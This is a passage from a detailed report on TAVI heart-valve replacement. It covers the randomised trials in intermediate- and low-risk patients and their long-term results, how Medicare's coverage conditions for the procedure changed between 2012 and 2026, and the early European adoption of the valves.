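This time the investigators expressed the margin as a ratio. TAVI would pass if the data ruled out a risk of death or disabling stroke more than 1.2 times the risk after surgery. They expected 30% of surgical patients to have such an event within two years, so they would have tolerated up to 36% after TAVI. The actual surgical rate was 21.1%, so the same ratio allowed only about 25%. A margin fixed in percentage points would not have tightened when events turned out to be rarer than expected.

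In the PARTNER 2 trial of intermediate-risk patients, 19.3% of those assigned to TAVI died or had a disabling stroke within two years, compared with 21.1% of those assigned to surgery. The ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09), and the top of the interval was well below the 1.20 limit set for non-inferiority. Disabling strokes, which had been a worry in the earlier trials, were about equally common (6.2% after TAVI and 6.4% after surgery). Life-threatening bleeding occurred within 30 days in 10.4% of TAVI patients and 43.4% of surgical patients.

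The average combined different results for the two routes. Among patients whose arteries allowed the groin approach, the rate of death or disabling stroke was about a fifth lower after TAVI than after surgery. Among those who needed the chest approach, it was about a fifth higher after TAVI, although this increase could be due to chance. PARTNER 1A had shown the same pattern, and PARTNER 3 later admitted only patients suitable for the groin approach. TAVI's results therefore improved partly because investigators stopped offering it to patients with unsuitable arteries.

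SURTAVI compared Medtronic's self-expanding valves with surgery, using a non-inferiority margin of seven percentage points. Within two years, 12.6% of TAVI patients died or had a disabling stroke, compared with 14.0% of surgical patients. About a quarter of the TAVI patients needed a new pacemaker within 30 days, roughly four times as many as after surgery.

The FDA approved the Sapien XT and the newer Sapien 3 for intermediate-risk patients in August 2016, and CoreValve and its successor Evolut R in July 2017. Nobody in PARTNER 2A had received the Sapien 3. The evidence for it came from a study of 1,077 patients that had no control group of its own, so investigators compared the results with those of PARTNER 2A's surgical patients. This was weaker evidence than a randomised trial would have given, but a new valve might be obsolete before such a trial finished.

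### Low-risk patients

Most people with severe aortic stenosis are at low surgical risk, so extending transcatheter implantation to them would add the most patients. This step was also the hardest to justify, because surgery already gave them good results.

In PARTNER 3, all the TAVI patients were to receive the Sapien 3 valve through the groin. The investigators excluded frail patients, those with a bicuspid valve (one with two leaflets instead of three) and those whose anatomy made either treatment more dangerous. The composite endpoint was death, stroke or rehospitalisation within one year, with a margin of six percentage points.

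TAVI was superior to surgery, not just non-inferior. One of these events occurred in 8.5% of TAVI patients and 15.1% of surgical patients, and the whole confidence interval favoured TAVI. Most of the events were hospital readmissions, which occurred in 7.3% of the TAVI group and 11.0% of the surgical group. Deaths were few, at 1.0% and 2.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Early recovery was easier after TAVI than after surgery. TAVI patients usually left hospital after three days and surgical patients after seven. New atrial fibrillation developed within 30 days in 5.0% of TAVI patients and 39.5% of surgical patients. After a month, 3.9% of the TAVI group had died or scored poorly on a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life, compared with 30.6% of the surgical group.

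Popma, Deeb and colleagues (2019), in *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement with a Self-Expanding Valve in Low-Risk Patients*, reported the Evolut Low Risk trial on the same day. They estimated that 5.3% of TAVI patients and 6.7% of surgical patients would die or have a disabling stroke within two years. They had planned to analyse the data once 850 patients had completed one year of follow-up, and by then only 137 had completed two. They used a statistical model to predict the outcomes of the others from their last known condition. This method was legitimate and specified in advance, but the evidence came mostly from one year of follow-up.

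Evolut also shows that a fixed margin becomes looser in relative terms when events are rarer than expected. The investigators had assumed that 15% of patients would have an event, so a margin of six percentage points allowed an increase of two-fifths. The surgical rate was only 6.7%, so the same margin allowed the rate to nearly double. As in PARTNER 1A, the result was better than the margin required, because the interval excluded an excess of more than 2.1 points.

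The death rate was 4.5% in both Evolut groups. The difference came from disabling strokes, with estimated rates of 1.1% after TAVI and 3.5% after surgery. In PARTNER 1A, strokes had been more common after TAVI. Better equipment, healthier patients and easier access probably all contributed to the reversal, but because they changed together, these trials cannot separate their effects.

The surgical patients in the trials may also have had more strokes than usual. *Comparison of Outcomes Between Low-Risk Aortic Valve Replacement Trials* (Mori, Shioda and colleagues, 2025) examined a registry of 25,811 surgical patients who resembled those in the low-risk trials. Their 30-day death rate was about the same as in the trials, but only 1.2% had a stroke. In PARTNER 3, the 30-day stroke rate was 2.4% after surgery and 0.6% after TAVI. If the surgical rate had matched the registry's, TAVI's advantage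 would have been 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.8. Part of the difference between the trial and the registry may arise because every patient in PARTNER 3 had a neurological examination at 30 days, which would pick up mild strokes that an ordinary hospital might miss.

The FDA approved both manufacturers' valves for low-risk patients in August 2019, five months after the trial results appeared. After each of the first two PARTNER publications, it had taken more than a year to grant approval. Most of the low-risk evidence covered about a year, but these patients could expect to live for a decade or more, so the FDA required the manufacturers to keep following the trial participants for ten years. It next widened approval in 2025, to patients without symptoms, after the EARLY TAVR trial.

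### The benefit per patient

The number needed to treat is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. In PARTNER 1B, the one-year death rates were 50.7% and 30.7%, a difference of 0.20, so doctors had to treat five patients to prevent one death. In PARTNER 3, the rates were 2.5% and 1.0%, a difference of 0.015, so doctors had to treat about 67 patients to prevent one death.

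For every 1,000 patients, TAVI prevented about 200 deaths in the first year among the inoperable and about 15 among the low-risk. The figure of 15 is doubtful because it comes from only about five deaths in the TAVI group and 11 in the other. In Evolut the death rates were equal, so a number needed to treat cannot be calculated.

These figures compare TAVI with different alternatives. Without TAVI, inoperable patients would get no new valve, whereas low-risk patients would get one through surgery. Many of the low-risk patients would have become seriously ill and died without a new valve, so TAVI may do as much for their stenosis as for anyone's, even though the advantage of offering it as well as surgery was smaller.

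In PARTNER 3, TAVI prevented one death, stroke or readmission within a year for every 15 patients who had it instead of surgery. In Evolut, it prevented one case of new atrial fibrillation for every four patients treated, but one extra patient in every nine needed a pacemaker. For a low-risk patient, TAVI mainly offered an easier recovery, but it carried a risk of a heart-rhythm problem that might last for life.

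A treatment with a small benefit per person can still do a lot of good across a large population, but a smaller unexpected harm is enough to outweigh that benefit. If TAVI later turned out to cause one extra death for every 50 patients, it would still have been a clear gain for the inoperable patients in PARTNER 1B. Among the patients in PARTNER 3, those extra deaths would outnumber the deaths TAVI prevented in the first year.

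### Trials outside the manufacturers' programmes

Edwards or Medtronic paid for the trials that led to the approvals. Two later trials, funded mainly by public or charitable bodies, tested TAVI under conditions closer to ordinary practice.

UK TAVI, funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, enrolled patients aged 70 or over at 34 centres. Doctors could use any valve with a CE mark and any route. The average age was 81, so many patients counted as low-risk on the STS score but were older than those in PARTNER 3. The main outcome was death at one year, with a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. By then, 4.6% of patients had died after TAVI and 6.6% after surgery. The upper end of the confidence interval was an excess of 1.2 points with TAVI, which was within the margin. The main outcome did not include readmission, so the result did not depend on doctors'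 decisions about whom to admit.

In DEDICATE, 38 German hospitals treated 1,414 patients aged 65 or over at low or intermediate risk. The German Centre for Cardiovascular Research and the German Heart Foundation supported the trial. After a year, 5.4% of TAVI patients and 10.0% of surgical patients had died or had a stroke. For deaths alone the rates were 2.6% and 6.2%, or about one fewer death for every 28 patients treated with TAVI instead of surgery. That is a bigger gain than in PARTNER 3, and strong evidence that the early advantage was not limited to company-run trials in selected American hospitals.

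The results were less encouraging in NOTION-2, a Nordic trial of the youngest group, low-risk patients aged 75 or under. Unlike PARTNER 3, it included people with bicuspid valves. Within a year, 10.2% of TAVI patients and 7.1% of surgical patients had died, had a stroke or been rehospitalised. The confidence interval was wide enough that either treatment could be clearly better.

Almost all of the difference came from the 100 patients with bicuspid valves. Among them, 14.3% (seven patients) had an event after TAVI and 3.9% (two patients) after surgery. In patients with ordinary three-leaflet valves, the rates were nearly equal, at 8.7% and 8.3%. The bicuspid comparison is uncertain because it rests on so few events, but there is a plausible mechanism. A bicuspid valve often has an oval opening and uneven calcium, which can stop a round frame from expanding fully. Bicuspid valves are also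 especially common in younger people with aortic stenosis. Until a larger trial settles the matter, the results in three-leaflet valves are a poor basis for recommending TAVI to people with bicuspid valves.

### What happened after five years

The early advantage of TAVI in PARTNER 3 faded with time. *A “Watchful Surgery” Approach* reports the five-year rates of the composite outcome. *Transcatheter or Surgical Aortic-Valve Replacement in Low-Risk Patients at 7 Years*, on CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, reports the seven-year figures.

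| PARTNER 3 outcome | Treatment | One year | Five years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or rehospitalisation | TAVI | 8.5% | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| Death, stroke or rehospitalisation | Surgery | 15.1% | 27.2% | 37.2% |
| Death | TAVI | 1.0% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Death | Surgery | 2.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |

TAVI's advantage in the composite fell from about six or seven percentage points at one year to 2.6 at seven years. Over that period, the share of patients with an event rose by 26 points in the TAVI group and 22 in the surgical group, so surgery's worse first year was not the only difference between the groups.

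This doesn't necessarily mean that TAVI valves were starting to do worse. The composite counts only a patient's first event, and more surgical patients than TAVI patients had one in the first year. The surgical patients who remained event-free may have been hardier, and would have done better later with either valve.

That explanation does not work for deaths, since everyone alive stays in the count. By seven years, the death rate was 2.7 percentage points higher after TAVI than after surgery. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives an interval from about two points lower to nearly eight points higher. Chance could explain the difference, but as *Beyond survival*, a commentary on younger patients, points out, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove equivalence.

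The Sapien 3 has lasted well so far. By seven years, 6.9% of TAVI valves and 7.3% of surgical valves had failed, according to CTSNet. *State of Art of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* gives reintervention rates of 6.7% and 6.0%. A separate analysis by Ternacle and colleagues, covered in the American College of Cardiology's *PARTNER 3* (2026), also found low and similar rates of valve deterioration in the two groups. Leaks around the frame were more common after TAVI (17% compared with 2%), although NEJM Clinician describes most as mild.

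The two groups' quality of life converged earlier. TAVI patients recovered faster and kept a small advantage for about two years. In August, the American College of Cardiology's *PARTNER 3* (2026) reported that 66% of TAVI patients and 67% of surgical patients were alive and in favourable health at seven years.

The results for Medtronic's valves are less reassuring. At six years, 23.3% of TAVI patients in Evolut Low Risk had died or had a disabling stroke, compared with 20.4% of surgical patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EVOLUT LOW RISK* (2026). The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the two-year estimate, which favoured TAVI.

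Repeat procedures on the valve became more common after TAVI than after surgery. CTSNet's *Six year outcomes after transcatheter vs surgical aortic valve replacement* gives six-year rates of 5.5% for TAVI and 3.3% for surgery, a gap that could still be due to chance. Among patients with seven-year data, the rates rose to 9.8% and 6.0%, and the gap became statistically significant. Leakage accounted for the gap, with 5.6% of TAVI patients needing another procedure for it, compared with 1.6% of surgical patients. Repeat procedures for renewed narrowing were almost equally common in the two groups.

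One trial's results at seven years call for caution, particularly while some patients have yet to reach that point. But the surgical groups in Evolut and PARTNER 3 had the same reintervention rate at seven years, 6.0%, while the TAVI groups differed. This suggests that the problem lies with Medtronic's valves or how operators implanted them, and may not extend to TAVI as a whole. A comparison across two trials cannot settle the point, though results at ten years should help. Evolut also used several generations of Medtronic's valve and a mixture of surgical valves, a limitation noted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Evolut Low Risk Trial* (2026).

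One trial, NOTION, has already followed patients for that long. It was earlier and smaller than NOTION-2, and compared CoreValve with surgery in 280 patients, most of them at low risk. The review *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation/Replacement (TAVI/TAVR)* reports no significant difference in death, stroke or heart attack after ten years. The patients were 79 on average at the start, and more than 60% had died by the end. The result is reassuring for people of that age, but only a minority of the valves had to last the full ten years.

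### What a patient of 60 still cannot know

The FDA defined its low-risk indication by surgical risk, with no minimum age, so it includes healthy 60-year-olds, but few of them took part in the trials. In PARTNER 3 the mean age was 73 and the standard deviation just under six years. If ages were roughly normally distributed, only 1–2% of patients were 60 or younger. That is fewer than 20 people in the entire trial, too few for any useful estimate.

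A person of 60 may live another 20 years or more, nearly three times as long as the follow-up in PARTNER 3. Valves made of animal tissue rarely fail in the early years but fail more often later, so a failure rate of 7% at seven years does not imply 20% at twenty. Surgical tissue valves also tend to wear out faster in younger patients, and the same may be true of TAVI valves.

A patient choosing at 60 is therefore choosing a sequence of valves, and these trials compared only the first. The patient might have surgery now and TAVI inside the surgical valve later, when open-heart surgery would be more dangerous. Or they could start with TAVI and have a second TAVI valve placed inside the first, if there is enough room and the coronary arteries stay open. Otherwise a surgeon would have to cut out the old frame, which may by then have grown into the wall of the aorta. *State of Art of Transcatheter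 Aortic Valve Implantation* reports that in Evolut, a notable share of the TAVI patients who needed another procedure had the valve surgically removed.

Side effects also matter more for patients with longer to live. An 83-year-old may need a pacemaker for a few years, but a 60-year-old may need one for decades, with repeated battery changes and check-ups. A mild leak that does no visible harm in seven years could still strain the heart over twenty.

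Finally, the low-risk trials did not compare TAVI with mechanical valves, which are an option for a patient of 60. A mechanical valve seldom wears out, so it is the option most likely to spare the patient a second operation, but it requires taking blood-thinning drugs for life. PARTNER 3 compared TAVI only with surgical tissue valves, and the Evolut trial excluded candidates for mechanical valves.

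## How did Medicare use payment rules to control who could implant the valve?

The FDA approved the Sapien valve for inoperable patients in November 2011 without specifying which American hospitals would implant it. Six months later, Medicare set out which hospitals it would pay for the procedure, and on what terms.

### Why the payer could set conditions the FDA did not

The FDA regulates the companies that make devices. It can require a manufacturer to train doctors or run further studies, but Congress has barred it from interfering in how doctors use a device that is legally on sale. A cardiologist can therefore implant an approved valve in a patient the approval doesn't cover without breaking any FDA rule.

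CMS cannot stop a company from selling a valve, but it can refuse to pay hospitals and doctors for implanting it. For TAVI this was close to a veto, because patients in the first trials were 83 or 84 on average, and almost all Americans of that age have Medicare. A hospital that failed to meet CMS's conditions could still legally implant valves, but it would have needed another source of money for nearly every patient.

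The two agencies also apply different legal tests. The FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective for a stated group of patients. Medicare may pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and CMS judges that by the results in Medicare beneficiaries, who are often older and sicker than the people in trials. CMS can pay when the evidence is good enough and refuse when it is not, but if it refuses, few patients get the treatment and the evidence hardly improves.

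Coverage with evidence development is a third option. It rests on a separate clause of the Social Security Act, which lets Medicare pay for care that is part of research. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality must support the research under section 1142 of the Act. Legally, each TAVI that Medicare paid for under this policy was therefore part of a study, even when the doctor and patient regarded it as ordinary treatment. The hospital sent the patient's data to a registry and put the registry's trial number on its bill.

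Citeline's *CMS Policy Sets Boundaries On Transcatheter Valve Procedure*, a trade press report on the 2012 decision, called this level of restriction by a payer "rare for a technology so early in its life cycle". The STS and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) had themselves asked CMS for a national rule.

### The conditions of May 2012

The rule, which took effect on 1 May 2012, was a national coverage determination, which binds Medicare throughout the country. CMS's revised version, *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)* (2019), kept the original's structure and many of its clauses.

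Under the first clause, Medicare would pay for TAVI in patients with symptoms of aortic stenosis if the FDA had approved both the valve and its delivery system for patients like them. It would not pay if a patient's other illnesses would cancel the benefit. Because the clause did not mention surgical risk, Medicare needed no new decision to pay for high-risk, then intermediate-risk and low-risk patients as the FDA extended its approvals to them. The FDA's 2025 approval for patients without symptoms did not extend payment automatically, because the clause covered only patients with symptoms.

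The second clause required two cardiac surgeons to examine the patient in person, independently of each other, and write down their reasons for or against open surgery. This resembled the entry rule for PARTNER 1B. The requirement suited a device approved only for inoperable patients, because the surgeons' refusal to operate made a patient eligible. It was less suitable for high-risk patients, since surgeons were willing to operate on them and the question was which treatment was better.

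The heart team looked after the patient before and after the procedure, and its surgeon and interventional cardiologist both had to take part in the operation itself. The medical reason was that a surgeon would already be in the room if the valve slipped into the heart or the frame tore the aorta. The requirement also prevented either specialty from taking the procedure away from the other.

The hospital needed its own heart valve surgery programme and an intensive care unit whose staff had experience with open-heart valve patients. It also had to meet volume requirements. A hospital new to TAVI must have performed at least 50 aortic valve replacements in the previous year, including ten in high-risk patients. CMS had no TAVI results from such a hospital to examine, so it relied on the hospital's experience with surgery and other catheter procedures. In 2012, it was not yet known whether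 that experience predicted good results with TAVI.

Finally, both the hospital and its heart team had to take part in an audited national registry.

### Off-label use and the dispute over superiority

Doctors could still use TAVI outside the FDA's indication, but Medicare would pay for such use only within a clinical study that CMS had approved; entering the patient in the registry was not enough. Under the 2019 text, the study's investigators must measure patients' quality of life before TAVI and for at least a year afterwards, and must answer at least one of seven questions about death, stroke and other harms. They must publish the results within 12 months of completing the main data collection, even if the trial fails. They must also explain how far the results should apply to groups that trials often under-represent.

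CMS lists 44 studies that it approved between May 2012 and April 2026, 39 of them sponsored by companies. The list includes most of the American trials that later led the FDA to widen its approvals: PARTNER II, SURTAVI, PARTNER 3, Evolut Low Risk and EARLY TAVR. CMS approved PROGRESS, the trial in moderate stenosis, in September 2021, five years before its results came out. A study approved in February 2025 randomises people whose TAVI valve has failed to either a second valve inside the first or surgical removal. It bears on what happens to younger patients when a first valve wears out.

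This clause restricted off-label use and helped finance research on it. Medicare paid for the care of trial patients, which a manufacturer or hospital would otherwise have had to fund. When CMS approved a trial of its new valve, Anteris Technologies (2026) told investors that the decision should help it bring American hospitals into the trial.

In 2012 there was a dispute over whether these studies should have to be designed to show that TAVI was better than the existing treatment. The argument for this requirement is that a public insurer should not fund a treatment on evidence that allows it to be worse than the old one. Non-inferiority trials can allow a wide margin for this, as PARTNER 1A did.

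But many patients who could have surgery wanted TAVI because they expected an easier recovery, even if they would live no longer than with surgery. A requirement to show fewer deaths could exclude a treatment that they had good reason to prefer. It would also have made trials far larger. In PARTNER 1A, which had 699 patients, the death rates at one year differed by 2.6 percentage points. A trial would need nearly 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of that size.

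CMS accepted trials that tested for non-inferiority rather than superiority. On the day the rule took effect it approved PARTNER II, whose randomised comparison in intermediate-risk patients tested non-inferiority, and it approved SURTAVI four months later. The 2019 rule seems to demand superiority, because it requires that a study's principal purpose be to test whether the treatment "meaningfully improves health outcomes". Yet in April 2026 CMS approved the Anteris trial, which tests only whether the company's valve is non-inferior to TAVI valves already on sale. The trial will randomise about 1,000 patients and count deaths, strokes and cardiovascular admissions over one year.

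### The TVT Registry

CMS approved the STS/ACC Transcatheter Valve Therapy (TVT) Registry. The two societies that own it represent the surgeons and cardiologists who perform TAVI, so they had the expertise to design it, but it also measured their own members' results.

CMS set four requirements that made the registry less likely to overstate how well patients did. Hospitals had to enter TAVI patients consecutively, so they could not leave out the ones who did badly. The registry had to accept every manufacturer's valve. It had to follow each patient for at least a year, because a count of deaths in hospital would miss most of the harm. It also had to be audited, with hospitals' entries checked against the underlying medical records.

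The 2019 rule lists eight outcomes that the registry must track:

- death from any cause
- stroke
- transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode
- major vascular events
- acute kidney injury
- repeat procedures on the aortic valve
- a new permanent pacemaker
- quality of life

The registry must also hold enough information about patients, doctors and hospitals for analysts to work out which characteristics predict each outcome. CMS wanted public answers to four questions: how results outside trials compare with those in the pivotal trials, how long the valves last, what happens to patients in the long term, and which features of the patient's illness and the procedure affect the outcome.

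A year of follow-up is too short to answer the questions about durability and long-term results. CMS accepted that analysts might need to add Medicare's own claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors submit. Claims show whether a patient has died, returned to hospital or had another valve procedure, even at a different hospital years later. They are much less useful for detecting a valve that has begun to leak or narrow but has not yet been treated. Finding those valves requires regular ultrasound scans, which trial participants have on a fixed schedule and other patients may not. The best evidence on durability therefore still comes from the long follow-up of the randomised trials, even though CMS had intended the registry data to be used to study it.

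The FDA also used the registry data to expand the valve's approved uses. Its first approval of Sapien covered only the route through the groin, which excluded inoperable patients with unsuitable leg arteries. In February 2013, CMS approved a study of other routes in inoperable patients. The sponsors were the STS and the ACC's foundation, which also run the registry. That September, the FDA removed the restriction on routes from Sapien's label, relying on registry data and experience in Europe without asking for a new randomised trial. In 2017 it again relied on registry data when it allowed doctors to place a Sapien 3 inside a failed surgical valve in high-risk patients.

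This was a quick way to widen an indication, and it was probably reasonable for inoperable patients, since the lack of a surgical comparison mattered less when they could not have surgery. The method would be much weaker for patients with a good alternative. PARTNER 2A showed that the chest approach might be worse than surgery, which a registry containing only TAVI patients could not have shown.

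### The advisory meeting of 2018 and the revision of 2019

In 2018, CMS reconsidered the rule and asked its outside advisers, the Medicare Evidence Development & Coverage Advisory Committee, about volume requirements. According to Citeline's *Medicare Advisors Mostly Favor TAVR Center Volume Thresholds*, the committee met on 25 July and compared the existing minimum volumes with a possible replacement that tied payment to quality measures. Members generally supported keeping the minimums.

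Minimum volumes are a cruder test than a quality measure, because patients care about a hospital's results and not about how busy it is, but CMS can apply them to any hospital. Small hospitals produce too few results to judge. Suppose that 3% of TAVI patients nationally die within 30 days, and that the risk is twice as high at one hospital treating 20 patients a year. That hospital would still have no deaths in about 29% of years, compared with about 54% for a hospital of the same size with the average risk. An inspector could not reliably tell the two apart from one year's figures, and the problem is worst at the smallest hospitals, where inexperience is most likely.

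The professional societies also supported minimum volumes, and recommended in 2018 that each hospital perform at least 50 TAVIs a year. CMS kept volume requirements in its June 2019 decision but set the TAVI minimum at 20.

| Requirement | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination before treatment | Two cardiac surgeons | One cardiac surgeon and one interventional cardiologist |
| New hospital, surgery | 50 aortic valve replacements in the previous year, 10 in high-risk patients | 50 open-heart operations in the previous year and 20 aortic valve procedures in the previous two years |
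| New hospital, catheter work | 1,000 catheterisations a year, including 400 coronary interventions | 300 coronary interventions a year |
| Surgeon new to TAVI | 100 aortic valve replacements in their career, 10 in high-risk patients; or 25 in one year; or 50 in two years | 100 open-heart operations in their career, 25 involving the aortic valve |
| Cardiologist new to TAVI | 100 procedures on the heart's structure in their career; or 30 a year on its left side, 60% of them balloon valvuloplasties | 100 procedures on the heart's structure in their career; or 30 a year on its left side |
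| Experienced hospital | 20 aortic valve replacements a year | 50 aortic valve replacements a year by either method, including 20 TAVIs |
| Experienced heart team | 20 TAVIs a year between the surgeon and the cardiologist | No separate minimum |

In both versions, experienced hospitals could meet the annual minimums as a total over two years.

The revision made it easier to start a programme but harder to keep one. In 2012 a new hospital needed 50 aortic valve replacements in a single year. From 2019 it could begin with 20 aortic valve procedures over two years. Once established, however, it had to do 50 replacements a year, up from 20. CMS was relying less on a hospital's surgical record and more on its work after it began offering TAVI.

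There is a good case for that change, since a hospital's surgical experience is only indirect evidence of how well it will perform TAVI. But the change also gives a hospital that has spent money on a programme, and is on course to perform fewer than 20 TAVIs, a reason to treat a borderline patient or to keep one that a larger hospital nearby could have treated. It also exposes patients to risk before the hospital has shown that it can attract enough cases.

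The final rule kept the requirement for joint operating, the registry, and the condition that data accompany payment. Citeline's *Manufacturers Support CMS’ New TAVR National Coverage Decision* reported that the rule stayed close to the March 2019 draft and that valve manufacturers supported it. The American Hospital Association expected the new flexibility to let more hospitals offer TAVI, according to its *Medicare updates national coverage policy for heart procedure* (2019).

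### The revision of 2026

After the EARLY TAVR trial, the FDA approved TAVI for people without symptoms. CMS's rule excluded these patients, so Edwards asked CMS to reconsider it. The review that CMS opened in December 2025 went beyond that request. Cardiac Interventions Today reported that CMS would also examine whether specific treatment conditions were still necessary to achieve the outcomes seen in clinical studies. The review therefore also covered the rules for patients with symptoms.

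The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), an American advocacy group, urged CMS to drop the evidence condition and "other outdated coverage requirements", and to pay for every FDA-approved use in aortic stenosis. Interventional cardiologists took a middle position: their professional body, the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions (SCAI), consulted its members and found broad support for keeping heart teams, outcome tracking and the registry, but also for loosening the requirements on operators and programmes (SCAI's *An Update on the TAVR National Coverage Determination Review*).

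CMS published its proposal on 15 June 2026 and took comments for a month. It proposed to end coverage with evidence development for patients with symptoms. Kelly's *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR* (2026) reported that patients without symptoms would gain coverage if they enrolled in a CMS-approved study. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Invites Comments on Proposed Decision Memo for TAVR* (2026) adds that the proposal would change the requirements for patient assessment, the procedure, and hospital and operator volumes. An AI-written blog post, Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS’s 2026 TAVR Proposal* (2026), says that the proposal would remove the hospital volume minimums and that participation in the TVT Registry would no longer be compulsory. The post is weak evidence, but the societies' requests in reply to the proposal are consistent with its account of the registry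 change.

In a joint letter on 15 July, the ACC, SCAI and STS (2026) credited the existing rule with establishing a sound framework through national registries and care by several specialties. *ACC, SCAI and STS Submit Feedback on Proposed TAVR NCD* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) gives their main requests. The societies wanted participation in a national audited registry to remain mandatory and hospitals to keep comparing their results with outside benchmarks. They were more flexible on volumes than in 2018, asking CMS to give more weight to a hospital's results and its range of specialists than to "rigid operator volume thresholds alone".

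The societies have an interest here, because the ACC and the STS own the registry that hospitals would have to join. Their argument may still be right, because without a common registry a hospital can count its own deaths but cannot tell whether another hospital would have lost fewer of the same patients. CMS also published comments that strongly supported the proposal, including one in which twenty patient, caregiver and health organisations, the Alliance among them, wrote that they "applaud and thank" the agency (CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) View Public Comments* (2026)).

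CMS announced its final decision on 10 September. As proposed, it ended the evidence condition for patients with symptoms and kept it for the newly covered patients without symptoms.

The published accounts give less detail about the other requirements. Circle Cardiovascular Imaging, a software company, reported that CMS had revised the criteria for pre-procedure assessment, the procedure itself and volumes. It gave no new numbers but expected more hospitals to be able to start programmes. At least one cardiac surgeon and one interventional cardiologist, both experienced in aortic valve disease, must still take part in every case review. The 2019 rule's only requirement for the operation itself was that both specialists take part, so CMS must have changed that requirement, but Circle did not say whether one operator may now work alone.

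Circle also did not report whether hospitals must still enter patients with symptoms in the TVT Registry. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026), a news item from a recruitment firm, does not mention the registry either. The societies' reaction on 11 September emphasised the "essential role of registries", but they could have written that whether or not the final rule kept the requirement. The June proposal's terms on the registry, volumes and single operators are not a safe guide to the final rule.

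### What led CMS to relax the rules

The 2019 rule required the registry to answer four questions but didn't specify a result or date that would end the evidence condition. It could have ended the condition once a certain number of patients had been followed for ten years, or once the death rate outside trials matched the rate within them. Without such an end point, the timing of each review depended largely on events elsewhere and on who asked for it.

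In 2019, CMS lowered the entry requirements but kept minimum volumes, as its advisers had generally favoured less than a year earlier. The change fits a concern about access to TAVI better than it fits new evidence that small programmes were safe. The immediate cause of the 2026 review was a new indication and a manufacturer's request to have it covered. The review also included the conditions for patients with symptoms, whom EARLY TAVR did not study.

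By 2026 there was still a reasonable case for ending the evidence condition for them. Several randomised trials had reported, two of them with seven years of follow-up, and it would be odd to keep treating a routine procedure as research. The case is weakest for younger low-risk patients, because it is still unclear how long the valves will last in them.

CMS had used the evidence condition both to help decide whether TAVI was worth paying for and to make hospitals report their results. Trials can eventually settle the payment question, but reporting is still needed afterwards because new hospitals and operators keep taking up the procedure and new valves keep coming into use. Once the payment question is settled, CMS needs another reason to require reporting.

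The societies could keep the registry going with voluntary participation. Many hospitals would probably stay, since they already have the staff and use the comparisons. But those with poor results, or with too few patients to justify the cost, would have the most reason to leave. If they left, the registry's average results would improve even if no hospital had improved, and analysts would no longer have data on the hospitals that most needed watching.

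The payment condition and the data collection continue for patients without symptoms. But it can be hard to tell who has symptoms, because people with a narrowed valve often become less active without noticing, and a doctor has to decide whether slight breathlessness on the stairs is a symptom or a sign of age. A hospital that wanted to avoid the extra work could classify a doubtful patient as having symptoms. The data on patients without symptoms would then omit some borderline cases, and it would be hard to detect how many.

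Medicare may also use coverage with evidence development again for a different disease. In aortic regurgitation, the valve leaks instead of narrowing, and in March 2026 the FDA approved the first TAVI valve for it, made by JenaValve. Medicare does not yet cover that valve, and conditional coverage would get it to start paying. In its comments on the June proposal, JenaValve (2026) suggested revised text that would have covered these patients through coverage with evidence development. CMS chose to review aortic regurgitation separately, and Zenopa reports that CMS expects to publish a proposed decision by March 2027.

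## How did control and speed of adoption differ between countries?

European hospitals had been buying TAVI valves for almost five years by the time Medicare's conditions took effect in May 2012. A CE mark allowed a manufacturer to sell its valve throughout the European market. Each country then decided which hospitals could implant the valve, who would pay and whether anyone would record the results.

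### The CE marks of 2007

CoreValve received its CE mark in April 2007 and Sapien in August, according to *Procedural and 30-day outcomes following transcatheter aortic valve implantation*, an account of CoreValve's first year on sale. Edwards intended Sapien for patients who could not have surgery and for those at high risk from it, the trade magazine DAIC reported in *CE Mark Approves Transcatheter Heart Valve* (2007). The FDA did not approve it for high-risk patients until October 2012, after a randomised trial.

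The European CE marks were based on the small early series, none of which had a control group. Piazza, Van Mieghem and Tzikas (2010) wrote in *Interpreting the current data on transcatheter aortic valve implantation* that all the evidence was still of this kind after more than 20,000 procedures worldwide.

The European professional societies for cardiologists and heart surgeons convened a committee in November 2007, when both valves were already on sale. Its statement, *Transcatheter valve implantation for patients with aortic stenosis*, described the valves as "under clinical investigation" and acknowledged that most of the data came from talks and that few papers had been published.

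Reported results improved after sales began. In the CoreValve report, which covers 646 patients, operators succeeded in 97% of procedures and 8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 12% in the 86-patient study published in 2007. This suggests that wider use had not made the procedure more dangerous, but the CoreValve report had no control group either.

*Transcatheter aortic valve replacement in Europe* (Mylotte, Osnabrugge and colleagues, 2013) counted 8,716 patients treated in 11 western European countries by the end of 2009, the year before the PARTNER 1B results came out. By the end of 2011, weeks after the first FDA approval, the total was 34,317.

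Americans waited four years longer than Europeans for Sapien and almost seven years longer for CoreValve. The delay probably led to more deaths among inoperable patients, given TAVI's results in PARTNER 1B. But it also made that trial easier to run, because Americans could get the valve only by joining a study. In Europe, a patient assigned to medical care could have asked another hospital for a valve that was already on sale.

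European doctors seem to have been fairly cautious at first. DAIC's *TAVI Restricted to Very Old or Very Sick Patients* (2012) describes the Sentinel registry, which recorded 4,571 patients in Israel and nine European countries between January 2011 and May 2012. Their average age was 81, and those aged 80 or under had more additional illnesses than older patients. Only 137 centres took part, while seven of the ten countries alone had 326 TAVI centres in 2011, so the registry may have missed the less careful hospitals.

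### France: authorised centres and a compulsory registry

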